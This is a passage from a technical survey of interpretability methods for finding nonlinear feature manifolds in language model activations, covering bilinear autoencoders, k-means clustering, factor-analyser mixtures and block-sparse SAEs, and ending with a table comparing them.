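The autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of numbers in the activation instead of the activation itself. An activation of 1,024 numbers has about a million such products, but the training loss can be computed without listing them. Dooms and Gauderis trained it on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Training the basic version took about 10 minutes on one consumer GPU.

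To find manifolds, they added a bottleneck that compresses 16,384 latents into 2,048 mixtures. Latents that the bottleneck mixes together are likely to belong to the same structure. They looked for latents that were mixed strongly with several others, combined the ten strongest partners in each case, and plotted text activations along the combination's three main directions. This method still groups latents after training, but it uses links the autoencoder learned during training.

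They inspected about 50 candidates and displayed "the most interesting ones". Of the four in their main figure, the first digits of years form an off-centre circle, uses of "new" form a triangle, and the other two look linear. They judged by eye that roughly half of the 50 had some nonlinear structure. This proportion can't be compared with the three clear finds among about 500 clusters in GPT-2, because visible nonlinearity is a much easier criterion to meet than being a recognisable, irreducible feature. They left causal tests for future work.

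### Clustering the activations themselves

The simplest alternative is to cluster the model's activations directly, without an autoencoder. A 2026 forum study collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran k-means on a sample of one million. It started with 64 clusters and kept splitting each in two until there were 2,048. The clusters matched categories such as place names, verbs and medical terms.

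In a test of the clusters, a language model saw two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and one from 20 different clusters, and had to pick the single-cluster set. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% when the same test used the 65,536 latents of an SAE instead of clusters. Guessing would give 50%.

The gap partly reflects how the snippets were chosen. With 64 clusters, the 20 snippets were the most typical 0.01% of about 161,000 candidates. An average SAE latent had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets included many on which it barely fired. The study gives this as a possible explanation.

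More importantly for curved features, the test measures only whether snippets have something in common. One cluster per weekday would pass, and so would a single cluster for all seven, but neither result would show that the weekdays form a ring. The test also uses the snippets closest to each cluster's centre, whereas a curve would show up in how the activations spread around that centre.

K-means also assigns each activation to exactly one cluster, although an activation usually contains several features. Four independent features with seven possible values each have 2,401 combinations, more than the 2,048 clusters. In two examples, the study replaced an activation with a cluster centre, and the model continued the text to match the cluster. But this replaces the whole activation, not just one feature.

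*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers, which gives each region of activation space its own low-dimensional subspace. Neighbouring regions can then approximate a curve piece by piece. The paper reports that this model outperforms other methods on benchmarks for locating concepts and testing their causal effects in language models. Dalili and Mahdavi also found some support for local subspaces. On GPT-2, a model that combined up to 16 of 256 local subspaces explained 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for 256 global principal components.

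A mixture still assumes that each activation comes from one region. When Fel and colleagues tried the factor-analyser method on their sums of manifolds, it scored only 0.38, because its weights represent uncertainty about which region is responsible, not the presence of several features. Summing the regions' contributions instead raised the score to 0.88. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* learns a set of subspaces instead of regions, by minimising distances between neighbouring activations.

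### How the methods compare

| Method | New training | Choices fixed in advance | Several features at once | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering SAE latents | None | None before training; τ or a cluster count afterwards | Yes, if the SAE separates them | Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral; one causal test of a weekday plane |
| Subspace-aware SAEs | 300 to 500 million tokens | Block size and number of active blocks | Yes | Better member prediction in GPT-2; month ring and steering in Mistral |
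| Block-sparse featurizers | A full training run | Block size and sparsity | Yes | Little, mostly vision |
| Bilinear autoencoders | About 8 million tokens for a small model | Number of latents and mixtures | Yes, but products between features add clutter | Selected plots from Qwen3-0.6B |
| K-means on activations | One million activations | Number of clusters | No | Coherent text; two examples of replacing activations |
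| Mixture of factor analysers | A full fit | Number of regions and their dimensions | Not in its standard form | Localisation and causal benchmarks |

Block size and τ both determine which directions are grouped together, but a mistake in block size is harder to correct. A feature gets split across several blocks if they are too small, while larger blocks can combine unrelated features and leave fewer blocks in total. With 24,576 latents, blocks of six leave only 4,096 separate units, which is wasteful if most features are single directions. Reconstruction error can't be used to choose the size because it keeps falling as blocks grow. Description length does give a best size, but Fel and colleagues tested it on a vision model.

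Trying several block sizes may still be practical. For Mistral, Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing the activations took about 25 times as long as training the subspace-aware SAE on them. If the activations were saved, training with a second block size would take about 4% as long as producing them did. Saving the activations for 500 million tokens would take about 4 TB of storage at 2 bytes per number.

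Blocks can also be clustered. The eight blocks for months in Mistral would still need to be grouped, and comparing the subspaces of 4,096 blocks takes far less work than comparing 65,536 single latents.
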